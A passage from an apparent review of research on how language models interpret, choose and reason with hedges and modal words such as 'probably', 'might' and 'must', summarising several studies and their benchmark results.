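GPT-5.5 did best, giving 15 different numbers with an average error of 4.5 points. GPT-5 followed with 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 6.0 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 6.6. Twelve of the 19 models had an average error of less than 10 points, which is about the leeway Kent allowed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average error of 15.0 and Gemma 4 8B had 20.7. Four models did worse than answering 50 every time: Qwen 14B, GPT-5.4-nano, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Mistral 7B's results were not distinguishable from a random reshuffling of its answers.

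Model size seems to affect the error more than the version number does. The full-size GPT-5 models all had errors between 4.5 and 7.2, while GPT-5.4-mini had 9.0 and GPT-5.4-nano 26.8. Models also differed in how consistently they chose words. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 almost always chose the same phrase, whereas Gemma 4 8B used about three different ones.

The larger models evidently know that likelihood words express different degrees of certainty, at least as a matter of definition. They may have learned the numbers partly from published surveys, in which case they could answer correctly without using the words that way themselves. The test also presents each word outside a sentence. In the 2024 experiment by Belem, Kelly and colleagues described earlier, models' numbers shifted with the truth of the hedged statement, so a model that gives a steady number for "unlikely"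 in isolation may not do so when the word appears in a sentence.

### Models as writers

A model could use likelihood words in unusual but consistent ways. If it wrote "perhaps" whenever it was nearly sure, a reader who learned this habit could still rely on the word. Liu and Cohan tested for this kind of consistency in May 2026 by comparing the hedges a model writes with its internal confidence.

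They estimated the confidence behind a sentence by generating 20 more replies to the same question. Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged whether each reply agreed with the sentence (counted as 1), contradicted it (0) or did neither (0.5), and the average of these scores was the model's internal confidence in the sentence. If 14 replies agree, 4 contradict and 2 do neither, the confidence is (14 + 1) / 20 = 0.75. A hedge's score is the average over all the sentences in which the model used it on a given dataset:

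score of a hedge = (sum of the internal confidence in the sentences containing it) / (number of those sentences)

Sentences without a hedge formed a separate category with its own score. The study covered 13 models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro; GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano; five sizes of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters; and Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B. Liu and Cohan instructed the models to answer questions from 11 datasets and express their uncertainty in words, with at most one hedge per sentence. They switched reasoning off, or set it to the minimum where they could not, so the results are close to those of direct answering.

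Different hedges received similar scores. The researchers measured the spread on each dataset by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean, then averaged the results over datasets. The paper's text gives a range of 0.17 to 0.29 across models, but its main table lists values as low as 0.08, for Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers conclude that models have limited ability to tell hedges apart by confidence.

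The narrow spread is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it looks. A model usually gives the answer to which it assigns the highest probability, so its answers mainly call for words from the upper half of the scale. Seven phrases in Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey have medians above 50%, from "better than even" at 60% to "almost certain" at 95%. The same calculation on those seven medians gives a spread of about 0.15, which is within the models' range of 0.08 to 0.29, so only the spreads at the low end of that range look small by comparison.

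The scores of individual hedges are more informative. These are the averages for Qwen3-32B on five of the datasets. SimpleQA and PopQA contain short factual questions, many of them obscure. HaluEval contains questions about whether an answer is made up, MMLU contains exam questions, and SciQ contains school science questions.

| Hedge | SimpleQA | PopQA | HaluEval | MMLU | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
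| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Within each column, the words are mostly in a sensible order. "Probably" scores higher than "possibly" on all 11 datasets, and higher than "might" on all but SimpleQA. The scores for "probably" and "likely" never differ by more than 0.05, which is reasonable because people give the two words the same median.

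The order does not hold across columns. "Possibly" on a science question goes with higher confidence (0.86) than "probably" on an obscure factual question (0.66), so a reader cannot assume that a hedge means the same thing for both kinds of question.

The same problem appears when scores from one set of questions are used to predict a model's confidence on another. Across models, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset and from 0.12 to 0.29 on questions from a different dataset. The error rose for every model, and GPT-5's went from 0.11 to 0.26. For many of the models, including GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the scores of hedges also rose and fell with the model's accuracy on each dataset, so a hedge's score depends in large part on how hard the questions are.

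People's use of hedges probably shifts too, since the meaning of a hedge depends partly on the event it describes. Some of the variation between datasets may therefore reflect ordinary English usage, but that seems unlikely to explain the value of 0.86 for "possibly".

### Rank agreement without the unhedged sentences

Even if scores change with difficulty, a model might always rank its hedges in the same order. Liu and Cohan checked this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two datasets give the same order, around 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The average was 0.68 or more for 11 of the 13 models, which looks like a stable ranking.

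However, the ranking included the sentences without hedges, and one item that always ranks first can raise the rank correlation even when the others are in random order. If unhedged sentences always come first and six hedges follow in random order, the correlation averages 0.375. With only four hedges, it averages 0.5.

When the researchers removed the unhedged sentences, agreement fell for 11 of the 13 models:

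| Model | With unhedged sentences | Hedges only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.68 | 0.80 |

The last two models are the exceptions, and neither their size nor their maker explains why. The fall is still the study's best evidence for a coarse split, because it depends only on order, so a narrow spread of scores cannot produce it.

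Qwen3-32B's 0.27 is also hard to reconcile with the table of its six hedges, which keep a fairly steady order. The disagreement presumably comes from its other expressions, such as "to my knowledge" or "reasonably certain". If so, this model has a rough order for the most familiar hedges but not for less familiar ones.

Telling models that they are self-aware did not improve their hedging. Liu and Cohan retested four models with a prompt that said they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, and the models spread their hedges over a narrower range than before. Llama 3.1 8B's spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

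### What agreement between samples can measure

All of these results depend on treating agreement between repeated answers as a measure of confidence. Agreement does capture how settled a model is on an answer. If a model gives 12 different birthplaces for the same person across 20 replies, it is guessing, however certain its wording.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers doesn't show that they are right. A model that has learned a false date will repeat it every time and score 1 for agreement. If it then writes "possibly", Liu and Cohan's measure counts this as hedging despite high confidence, even though a cautious reader is better off with the hedge. The measure also misses doubt that never changes the answer, such as when a model recognizes a type of question it often gets wrong.

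The wording of a hedge may also affect the measurement. "It might be Belgrade" and "it might be Zagreb" can both be true, so a judge that takes "might" literally would find no contradiction between them. That would raise the scores of weak hedges and push all the scores closer together. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-32B wrote that it was "uncertain" whether an athlete was born in Belgrade, and this sentence received a confidence of 1.00. It is hard to say what other reply would contradict it. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched human judgments on 98% of 300 test cases, but the human judges followed the same instructions, so they may have treated such sentences the same way.

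Terranova and colleagues compared several ways to estimate a model's internal confidence, using multiple-choice questions in the seven languages. The probabilities that models assign to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by agreement between samples, then hedges, then stated percentages. Calibration was better in English than in the other languages. Hedges did better than percentages even though percentages look more exact, which is a small point in favour of hedges.

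### Hedges inside written reasoning

Models that reason before they answer often hedge along the way, and those hedges can be a warning that the answer may be wrong. In April 2026, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026, *SELFDOUBT*) looked for hedges in the reasoning of seven models on questions from three multiple-choice collections (BBH, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro). They had the full reasoning text for Qwen3 4B and 14B and GPT-OSS 20B and 120B, but only the companies' shortened summaries for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

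For each model, the researchers compiled a list of hedging words and phrases from 90 of its own reasoning texts. They then counted the hedges in 5,455 reasoning texts. Of these, 1,384 (25.4%) contained no hedges, and 1,330 of those (96.1%) ended in a correct answer. Overall accuracy was about 80%, so answers with at least one hedge in the reasoning were correct about 75% of the time.

| Model | Share of reasoning without hedges | Accuracy of those answers |
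|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.9% | 57.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had only seven such cases, four of them correct, so its figure is unreliable. The signal is strong for the other models, but how often it appears depends on the model's style.

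Pandey and colleagues also reviewed the 54 wrong answers without hedges. They attributed 30 to faulty grading or answer keys and 16 to ambiguous questions, which leaves 8 real mistakes and would put the accuracy at 99.4%. The review could only raise the accuracy, because they did not check the answers already marked correct. They didn't review the hedged answers either, so the fair comparison is still between 96% accuracy without hedges and 75% with them.

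A lack of hedges may only mean that the question was easy. The length of the reasoning, which also grows with difficulty, separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.70. The number of hedges divided by one plus the number of checking phrases, such as "let me verify", scored 0.75, as did the model's stated percentage. Combining this ratio with the percentage raised the score to 0.79. Hedges therefore seem to carry some information beyond length. However, none of these scores accounts for how strong a hedge is, so "perhaps" and "not sure" count the same.

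A hedge can also be informative within one piece of reasoning yet give a misleading impression of the whole. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate the written reasoning of a larger one. In May 2026 they trained Qwen3-8B on DeepSeek-V3.2's solutions to medical exam questions. Before and after the training, the model wrote out its reasoning and then answered. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each step separately for factual errors, with instructions to ignore tone and expressions of confidence.

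Before distillation, steps with a hedge were 24.6 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps without one. Afterwards the difference was 23.1 points, so steps with a hedge were still the less reliable ones. But the share of wrong steps rose from 30.6% to 50.3%, while the overall rate of hedging rose only from 0.40 to 0.42. If those rates are the shares of steps with a hedge, the error rate of unhedged steps rose from about 21% to about 41%, nearly as high as that of hedged steps before distillation.

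The usual checks of accuracy and calibration would have missed this, because both improved when the model took a majority vote over 64 attempts, with accuracy rising from 74.7% to 84.1%. Two clinical experts who labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them found a gap in errors of about 13 points, smaller than Kimi-K2.6's but in the same direction. The finding may be specific to medicine, where a short answer leaves most claims in the reasoning unchecked. Errors did not increase on a set of school science questions.

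Models also continue to express doubt after their answer has settled. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (June 2026), Scalena, Candussio and colleagues tested three open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B, by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and making the model answer at once. The probability of the answer typically jumped at one sentence and hardly changed after that. Gemma 4 26B reached this point after 13 to 23% of its reasoning text, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%.

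The researchers then found that sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but", "check" or "let's" were about as common after the jump as before it. To test whether the later text mattered, they altered a fifth of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when the altered numbers came after the jump, but in only 61% when they came before it.

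"Wait" and "but" are not likelihood words, so this result doesn't show whether a model distinguishes "probably" from "possibly". Scalena and colleagues also kept only problems on which reasoning changed the outcome. Their result is compatible with *SELFDOUBT*. Doubt words may be more common on hard questions, and so predict errors over a whole piece of reasoning, without showing whether the model is still undecided when it writes them.

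### A fine scale or a coarse split

Petridis and colleagues' results suggest that large models have a graded vocabulary much like people's, while Liu and Cohan's suggest that they distinguish little more than hedged from unhedged claims. GPT-5 is in both studies and fits both descriptions. It converted numbers to words and back with an average error of 4.6 points out of 100. In its own writing, however, the order of its hedges was only loosely similar from one dataset to the next, with a rank correlation of 0.33. The settings were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the model can interpret the words as people do and does not consistently choose them by its own confidence.

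Other evidence for the coarse view is indirect. *SELFDOUBT* gets useful predictions from hedges without grading them, but grading might still add something. Jiang and colleagues found a single direction in Qwen3-8B's internal activity whose removal cut the probability that the next word would be a hedge from 0.504 to 0.0017. This direction seems to control caution in general, but the model could still use something else to choose between "probably" and "possibly".

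Qwen3-32B's "probably" outranks its "possibly" on every dataset, which the strict version of the coarse view cannot explain. Liu and Cohan themselves found that larger models' scores tend to form several clusters, while smaller models' scores have one dominant cluster. Most plausibly, larger models write with a few levels of certainty, perhaps "no hedge", "probably" and "possibly", and what each level means depends on the kind of question. Readers can therefore learn something by comparing a model's hedges on similar questions, but they will often be wrong if they convert each hedge into a percentage from Kent's scale.

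Two or three levels of certainty are enough for a model to keep "may cause" distinct from "causes" when it rewrites a text, though it may not do so. Combining an "almost certain" premise with a "likely" one requires a finer scale, which the model seems to use only when interpreting text.

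## Whether models reason correctly with "must" and "might"

To draw inferences with "must" and "might", a reasoner only has to track what is true in every possibility that hasn't been ruled out and what is true in at least one of them. It doesn't need a fine scale of certainty. In 2024, Holliday and colleagues tested 29 models on such inferences, and all of them made basic mistakes. Later studies offer evidence on whether the models lacked the ability or had it but didn't show it because they had to answer immediately.

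For each pattern of inference, the researchers wrote one question by hand and used other models to help write 19 more. They also made 20 versions with invented words, such as "If the flugel was blimmed, then the flugel was zargled", so that models could not answer from knowledge of the world. The rates at which models answered yes to the two versions correlated at 0.85, which suggests that most answers depended on the form of the argument.

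These are the scores of six of the models on patterns whose status is uncontroversial. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Direct answering | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.2% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 87.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.7% | 88.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.0% | 89.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.2% | 70.3% |

No model reached 90% when answering directly. Chain of thought removed most of the differences between the larger models. For example, it narrowed the gap between Claude 3 Opus and the higher-scoring Llama 3.1 405B from 15.5 points to less than one.

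### Accepting "might be both"

If a set of keys might be upstairs but might also be downstairs, it does not follow that the keys might be in both places at once. Each "might" is true if it holds in at least one possibility consistent with what is known, and the two possibilities can be different. Almost all the models accepted this kind of inference when answering directly. They also accepted the step from "it must be A or B" to "it must be A, or it must be B".

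These two patterns made up roughly an eighth of the uncontroversial questions. A model that got both wrong and everything else right would score about 87%, so the two patterns could account for most of the best models' errors.

The main example of "might be both" is a poor one, though, because its conclusion is plausible anyway. An envelope that might be upstairs and might be under a bed could easily be both, so a reader could accept the conclusion without thinking that it follows. Holliday and colleagues compared the models with the judgments of logicians and linguists and did not test ordinary people, who might make the same mistake.

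### Equivalent arguments with different verdicts

Suppose someone knows that the dog Fido is either inside or in the garden, but not which. The following argument then seems to have true premises, yet the person has no reason to accept its conclusion:

> Fido is inside, or else he must be in the garden. But it is not true that he must be in the garden. So Fido is inside.

Many models accepted the inference with "not must" in its second premise, perhaps because it looks like the valid pattern "A or B; not B; so A". But when the second premise was "Fido might not be in the garden", many models rejected the conclusion, even though "might not" and "not must" are equivalent and the models generally agreed that each implies the other.

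Logicians disagree about whether the first version is valid, so a model that accepts it isn't clearly wrong. But a model is inconsistent if it accepts one version, rejects the other and holds that their premises are equivalent. Even the GPT-4 models did this, with or without a chain of thought. When the researchers asked leading models all three questions in one conversation, the order of the questions strongly affected how often the answers were consistent.

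### The basketball example

The third finding concerns a conditional inside another conditional, as in the horse race described earlier. Only three basketball teams can win a championship. The Lakers are the favourites, the Warriors are close behind and the Celtics are far behind. It is certain that if the Warriors don't win, then the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't. It is likely that the Warriors won't win. But the conclusion that the Celtics will win if the Lakers don't is unlikely, because if the Lakers don't win, the Warriors probably will.

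When they answered directly, the models that did best on the other patterns all accepted the conclusion as likely. They could have rejected it using the odds given in the question, which were much lower for the Celtics than for the other teams. A chain of thought helped considerably, but most of the best models still accepted the inference surprisingly often.

### Sentence probability and logical form

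Since language models learn by predicting text, they might simply do better on questions whose wording is more predictable. In *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, Wang and Shi (2025) tested this possibility on ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mixtral. They combined four rules of inference, each in a valid and an invalid version, with three kinds of claim (plain, possible and certain), which gave 24 logical forms with 1,000 questions each.

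The models could not reason before answering. A model's score on a question was the probability it gave to the correct answer divided by the total probability it gave to "Yes" and "No". For example, a model that gave 0.3 to a correct "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" would score 0.75.

Predictability was only very weakly correlated with the score on valid arguments (0.09 in absolute value). The type of argument and the modal word mattered more. Llama 3 70B scored 0.84 on questions about what is possible, 0.75 on plain ones and 0.55 on questions about what is certain. The models tended to answer "No" to questions about certainty, which lowers their scores on valid arguments regardless of their reasoning ability. Hasan and colleagues later found that most of the models they tested on "probably" had a fixed bias towards one answer.

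Wang and Shi also collected 710 answers from people, who were right only 59.5% of the time. They got 90% right on "if A then B; A; so B", but only 22.5% on the fallacy "if A then B; B; so A". The type of argument had a statistically significant effect on their accuracy, but the modal word did not. The models' tendency to answer "No" to questions about certainty therefore doesn't seem to come from copying human reasoning.

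For comparison, Wang and Shi gave 2,000 of the questions to o1, an OpenAI model from 2024 that reasons before it answers. It made no mistakes on plain claims or claims about possibility, but scored 77.3% on claims about certainty. Some of the answers marked wrong may be right. Suppose it is certain that Jane is watching a show or John is reading, but not certain that Jane is watching a show. Wang and Shi count it as valid to conclude that John is certainly reading, because their formula attaches a separate "certain" to each half of the first premise. If one "certain" covers both halves, which is the more natural reading, the conclusion doesn't follow.

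The same problem affects arguments of the form "if A then B; not B; so not A" when the claims are about certainty. The published averages imply that o1 accepted only about a third of these. But it also seems to have accepted about a quarter of the certainty arguments from "A or B" and "B" to "not A", which are invalid on either reading.

### Choosing the word that fits a story

*Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models* (Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen, 2025) used 150 short stories to test whether models know which modal word a situation calls for, a different skill from judging an argument. In one type of story, someone hides a toy in one of three boxes. If the story rules out two boxes, the toy must be in the third. If it rules out only one, the toy may be in either of the others. The models had to choose between "may" or "might" and "must" or "have to", and reply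 with just the word or a number. The study covered eight open-weight models from the Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 families, none of them reasoning models.

The four larger models chose correctly 80 to 95% of the time, and the four smaller ones 51 to 72%. Li and colleagues also counted how often a model was right about both versions of a story, which was 90.7% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 2.4% for Qwen2-7B. Since Qwen2-7B's overall accuracy was 51.2%, it must have given the same kind of answer to both versions in nearly 98% of pairs. The researchers did not test people, but adults scored 97 to 100% in an earlier study of a similar task.

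The models did better when the right word was "must" than when it was "may". Wang and Shi found the opposite pattern in their models, but they used a different task. A habit of answering "No" in their task and of choosing "must" in this one would produce both results. Wrongly choosing "must" is a more serious error than wrongly choosing "may", because "the toy must be in the blue box" is false when two boxes are left, while "the toy may be in the blue box" is still true when only that box is left, though weaker than it could be.

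In a second experiment, models had to choose "know", "believe" or "doubt" for each of eight statements about a story. There were 30 stories, and in each one a character moves an object without another character's knowledge. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, chose the right verb 72.8% of the time. If its mistakes had been random, it would have got all eight statements right for about 8% of the stories. It never did, so its mistakes were probably systematic. All the models did much better on statements about facts than on statements about what a character believed.

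### One argument under two rules

A model could do well on questions like these by learning one familiar logic, without being able to follow a different one when told to. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, August 2026) presents a test that separates the two abilities. It uses pairs of questions that have the same premises and conclusion and differ only in a stated rule about possible worlds, which changes the correct answer.

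In half of the pairs, the rule concerns accessibility, the relation that determines which worlds are possible from which. Every world is accessible from itself in both versions, and each version adds one condition:

- Symmetry: if world v is accessible from world w, then w is accessible from v.
- Transitivity: if v is accessible from w, and u is accessible from v, then u is accessible from w.

In one pair, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding at the current world. The conclusion is that every accessible world has access to a world where both are true. This follows if the access relation is symmetric, because every accessible world then has access to the current one. Transitivity alone isn't enough, because an accessible world might have a silent alarm and have access only to itself.

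Other arguments are valid only if accessibility is transitive. One is the step from "p is true at every accessible world" to "p is true at every world accessible from those". Suppose worlds 0 and 1 are accessible from each other, as are 1 and 2, but 0 and 2 are not. Accessibility is then symmetric but not transitive. If p is true at 0 and 1 and false at 2, then p is true at every world accessible from 0 but false at a world accessible from 1.

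The other half of the pairs concern which objects exist. Under one rule, everything that exists now also exists at every accessible world, and under the other, accessible worlds contain no new objects. Suppose that everything that exists now is registered at every accessible world. Only the second rule lets us conclude that everything at those worlds is registered, because without it a new object could be unregistered.

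There are 160 pairs, and the correct answer for each rule is "Yes" as often as "No". A model gets credit only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly. A model that ignored the argument and always answered "Yes" to symmetry and "No" to transitivity would get half of those pairs right, so reading only the rule would score 50%. Guessing each answer independently would score 25%, and always giving the same answer would score 0%. Automated theorem provers confirmed the correct answers.

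| Model | Accessibility pairs | Object pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, direct | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, direct | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, direct | 7.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, direct | 3.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, direct | 56.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning mode | 91.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

Four of the five models scored below 50% when answering directly, and three scored below chance. They usually gave the same answer under both rules. In a larger set of 400 accessibility pairs, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its answer with the rule in only 6.4% of the pairs where both replies were readable.

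Claude Sonnet 5's score of 65.0% probably understates its ability. It gave readable answers to both questions in only 72.5% of pairs, and Andrieu and Sileo counted the other pairs as wrong. It got 89.7% of the readable pairs right. If all its answers had been readable, it could have scored anywhere from 65% to 92.5%. In the larger set, nearly all of its unreadable replies were empty.

With the same prompts, reasoning mode raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's score from 4.4% to 88.1%. The evidence for GPT-5.6 Luna is weaker. Andrieu and Sileo tested it in reasoning mode only on the larger set of accessibility pairs, where its score rose from 18.2% to 63.7%. In each of those pairs, one rule is the other plus an extra condition, so any argument valid under the weaker rule is also valid under the stronger one. A model that relied on this pattern without reading the argument would score 60%, about the same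 as Luna.

Asking a model to write an explanation before it answers is not equivalent to reasoning mode. In a pilot with 50 accessibility pairs, GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, wrote up to five sentences before answering and got 30% right. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 86% right in reasoning mode. One of GPT-4.1's explanations wrongly inferred transitivity from "every world is accessible from itself".

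### Missing ability or hidden ability

Li and colleagues suggest that models express uncertainty poorly partly because they haven't adequately learned what epistemic modals mean. Holliday and colleagues likewise describe their results as gaps in basic logical reasoning. Alternatively, models may fail because many of these questions require trying out several arrangements of worlds, and a model that has to answer immediately can't write them out first.

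DeepSeek V4 Flash scored very low when it answered directly, but with reasoning mode on it got nearly nine pairs in ten right from the same prompts. Earlier low scores under direct answering are therefore weak evidence that models can't follow the logic. Direct answering doesn't always lead to low scores, though, since Claude Sonnet 5 did fairly well without reasoning mode.

Writing out their reasoning doesn't always make models more accurate. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024, none of them reasoning models, on single-step inferences such as "it is not certain that the economy will recover quickly, so it might not". Asking for a chain of thought raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 91.7% to 95.6% but lowered that of the other four by between 2 and 9 points. The researchers often found mistakes in the intermediate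 steps. The questions involved only "must", "might" and negation, so they needed little working out, and writing out steps gave the models several chances to make mistakes.

The result for DeepSeek V4 Flash also doesn't show whether models still make the mistakes of 2024. Andrieu and Sileo did not include the "might be both" pattern or the Fido argument, and their prompts stated the rules for possible worlds, which are left unstated in ordinary English. Holliday and colleagues added data for the o1 models to their public repository after submitting their paper, but the paper gives no scores for them.

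The closest later test is *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, October 2026), which compared four open-weight reasoning models (two GPT-OSS models, OLMo 3.1 32B Think and a Qwen3 model) with three models that do not reason by default. The reasoning models were nearly perfect on patterns where formal logic and everyday judgment agree. One of these was the invalid inference from "it must be raining or snowing" to "it must be raining", which is related to, but simpler than, the "must" pattern that almost all models got wrong in 2024.

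By the researchers' standard, the reasoning models did much worse where formal logic and everyday judgment differ. They almost always accepted arguments like "2 + 2 does not equal 5, so if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside", which is valid only when "if" is read as the textbook conditional. By contrast, most of the models in the 2024 study had rejected other bad arguments that the textbook conditional allows, such as concluding from "if the match is struck, it will light" that a match soaked in water would light if struck.

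Some of the answers Ozeki and colleagues count against the models are defensible. The researchers expect a "Yes" to "it might be raining, so it might not be raining", because people who say "might" usually suggest they aren't sure. But the conclusion is an implicature and doesn't follow logically, since "might" is also true when rain is certain. Every model gave the expected answer less than half the time. The researchers based their labels on the logic and linguistics literature and did not collect human judgments.

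They also told the models which standard to use. On the patterns where the two standards conflict, they scored each model by subtracting its share of everyday answers from its share of formal ones, so a score of 1 means always formal and −1 means always everyday. When told to use strict formal logic, most models scored close to 1. When told to answer as people naturally would, no model scored below about −0.65, and the two GPT-OSS models stayed near zero. Reasoning mode therefore seems to help most when a question calls for formal logic, and much less when the right answer depends on what a speaker would normally mean by "might".

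## Whether models reason correctly with "probably"

Tests of "must" and "might" leave out the range between possible and certain. Hasan and colleagues released a benchmark for that range in July 2026. It contains 14,320 short English questions about "probably" and related expressions, covering 13 patterns of inference based on Yalcin's work. Only 9 of the 29 models they tested beat random guessing on their main measure. They conclude that language models generally do not make these basic inferences consistently. This seems right for most of the smaller models, but the stronger ones are marked wrong for many replies that are at least as reasonable as those in the answer key.

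### The questions

Each question states one or two premises and asks about a conclusion. These examples are slightly shortened:

| Premises | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Savir is probably coming. | Is it true that Savir might come? | Yes |
| If Savir comes, Ashwin comes. Savir is probably coming. | Is it true that Ashwin is probably coming? | Yes |
| Savir might come. | Is it true that Savir is probably coming? | No |
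| Savir is probably coming. Ashwin is probably coming. | Is it true that they are probably both coming? | No |

Ten of the patterns are valid and three are invalid. Hasan and colleagues wrote two versions each of one valid and one invalid pattern, which gives 15 templates, 11 valid and 4 invalid. They phrased each question in five ways, such as "Is it true that…?" and "Does it follow that…?", and also wrote a negated version of each phrasing, for which they reversed the correct answer. They also varied the people's names and the occasion.

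The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini, two GPT-OSS models and 24 other open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Llama, Aya, Granite and Mistral families. Each model answered each question once, and any reply other than Yes or No counted as wrong. The researchers switched reasoning off wherever they could and set GPT-OSS to its lowest reasoning level, so the models answered directly or nearly so. Turning reasoning on could change the results a great deal, as it did when Andrieu and Sileo tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on modal logic.

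The mismatch noted earlier also affects a second pattern, the step from "if A then B" to "B is at least as likely as A". The printed formula makes the conditional only probable, but the question asserts it outright. This step too fails when the conditional is only probable. In the adjusted dinner example, Bob probably comes if Ann does, but Ann's chance of coming is 80% and Bob's is only 45%. The questions use a plain "if", so the answers in the key are right.

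Neth found exceptions to "if A then B; probably A; so probably B", but they do not affect the answer key either, because the questions use only plain sentences for B, such as "Ashwin comes to the party".

### Answer bias and the competence floor

Because most of the templates are valid, a program that always said Yes would get 73% of the plain (not negated) questions right. To expose such habits, Hasan and colleagues divide the questions into four groups. These are the scores of a strong model and a very small one:

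| Group | Correct answer | Opus 4.7 | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inference, plain question | Yes | 89.2% | 99.7% |
| Valid inference, negated question | No | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Invalid inference, plain question | No | 87.0% | 3.0% |
| Invalid inference, negated question | Yes | 24.8% | 87.8% |

They average the two groups where Yes is correct and the two where No is correct. For Opus 4.7:

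- Accuracy when Yes is correct: (0.892 + 0.248) / 2 = 0.570
- Accuracy when No is correct: (0.762 + 0.870) / 2 = 0.816

The answer bias is the first figure minus the second. Here it is −0.25, which Hasan and colleagues interpret as a preference for No. The competence floor is the lower of the two figures, here 0.570. A model that always gives the same answer has a floor of 0, and one that guesses at random has a floor of about 0.5.

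Qwen3 0.6B shows why the floor is useful. The model is right 54.8% of the time overall, but it achieves this by answering Yes to almost everything. Its bias is 0.84 and its floor is 0.095.

Hasan and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.82 between the floor and the size of the bias. Part of this correlation follows from the definitions, because the floor equals the average of the two accuracies minus half the size of the bias.

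### The main results

Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor, at 0.675, followed by Sonnet 4.6 (0.642) and Gemma 4 12B (0.614). Six other models had floors above 0.5: Qwen3 32B, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-OSS 20B, Opus 4.7, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemma 3 12B. Eleven models had floors below 0.3.

Across all models and question wordings, these were the accuracies for each pattern:

| Pattern | Valid? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
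| Probably A, so might A | Yes | 74.3% |
| If A then B; probably A; so probably B | Yes | 69.5% |
| Probably (A and B), so probably A | Yes | 69.5% |
| Probably A, so certainly A | No | 68.3% |
| B is at least as likely as A; probably A; so probably B | Yes | 67.4% |
| Must A, so probably A | Yes | 63.3% |
| B is at least as likely as A; A is at least as likely as not-A; so B is at least as likely as not-B | Yes | 60.4% |
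| Probably A, so it is not probable that not-A | Yes | 57.8% |
| Probably A, so probably (A or B) | Yes | 57.4% |
| If A then B; probably not B; so probably not A | Yes | 54.7% |
| If A then B, so B is at least as likely as A | Yes | 54.0% |
| Might A, so probably A | No | 44.7% |
| Probably A; probably B; so probably (A and B) | No | 42.8% |

The last two patterns are hard even without negation. The published figures imply that the models answered about 50% of the plain questions correctly on the step from "might" to "probably", and about 45% on joining two "probably" claims. On these two patterns, roughly half the models tended to answer Yes and half tended to answer No. Hasan and colleagues infer that a model's answer depended mostly on its tendency to say Yes or No, and little on the inference.

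Accuracy differed between the two versions of the joining pattern. In one, two people will each probably attend the same event. In the other, one person will probably attend an event and will probably give a presentation, and the question is whether that person will probably do both. On plain questions, Sonnet 4.6 correctly rejected the inference 96.5% of the time in the first version but only 56.5% in the second. Qwen3 14B fell from 100% to 4%.

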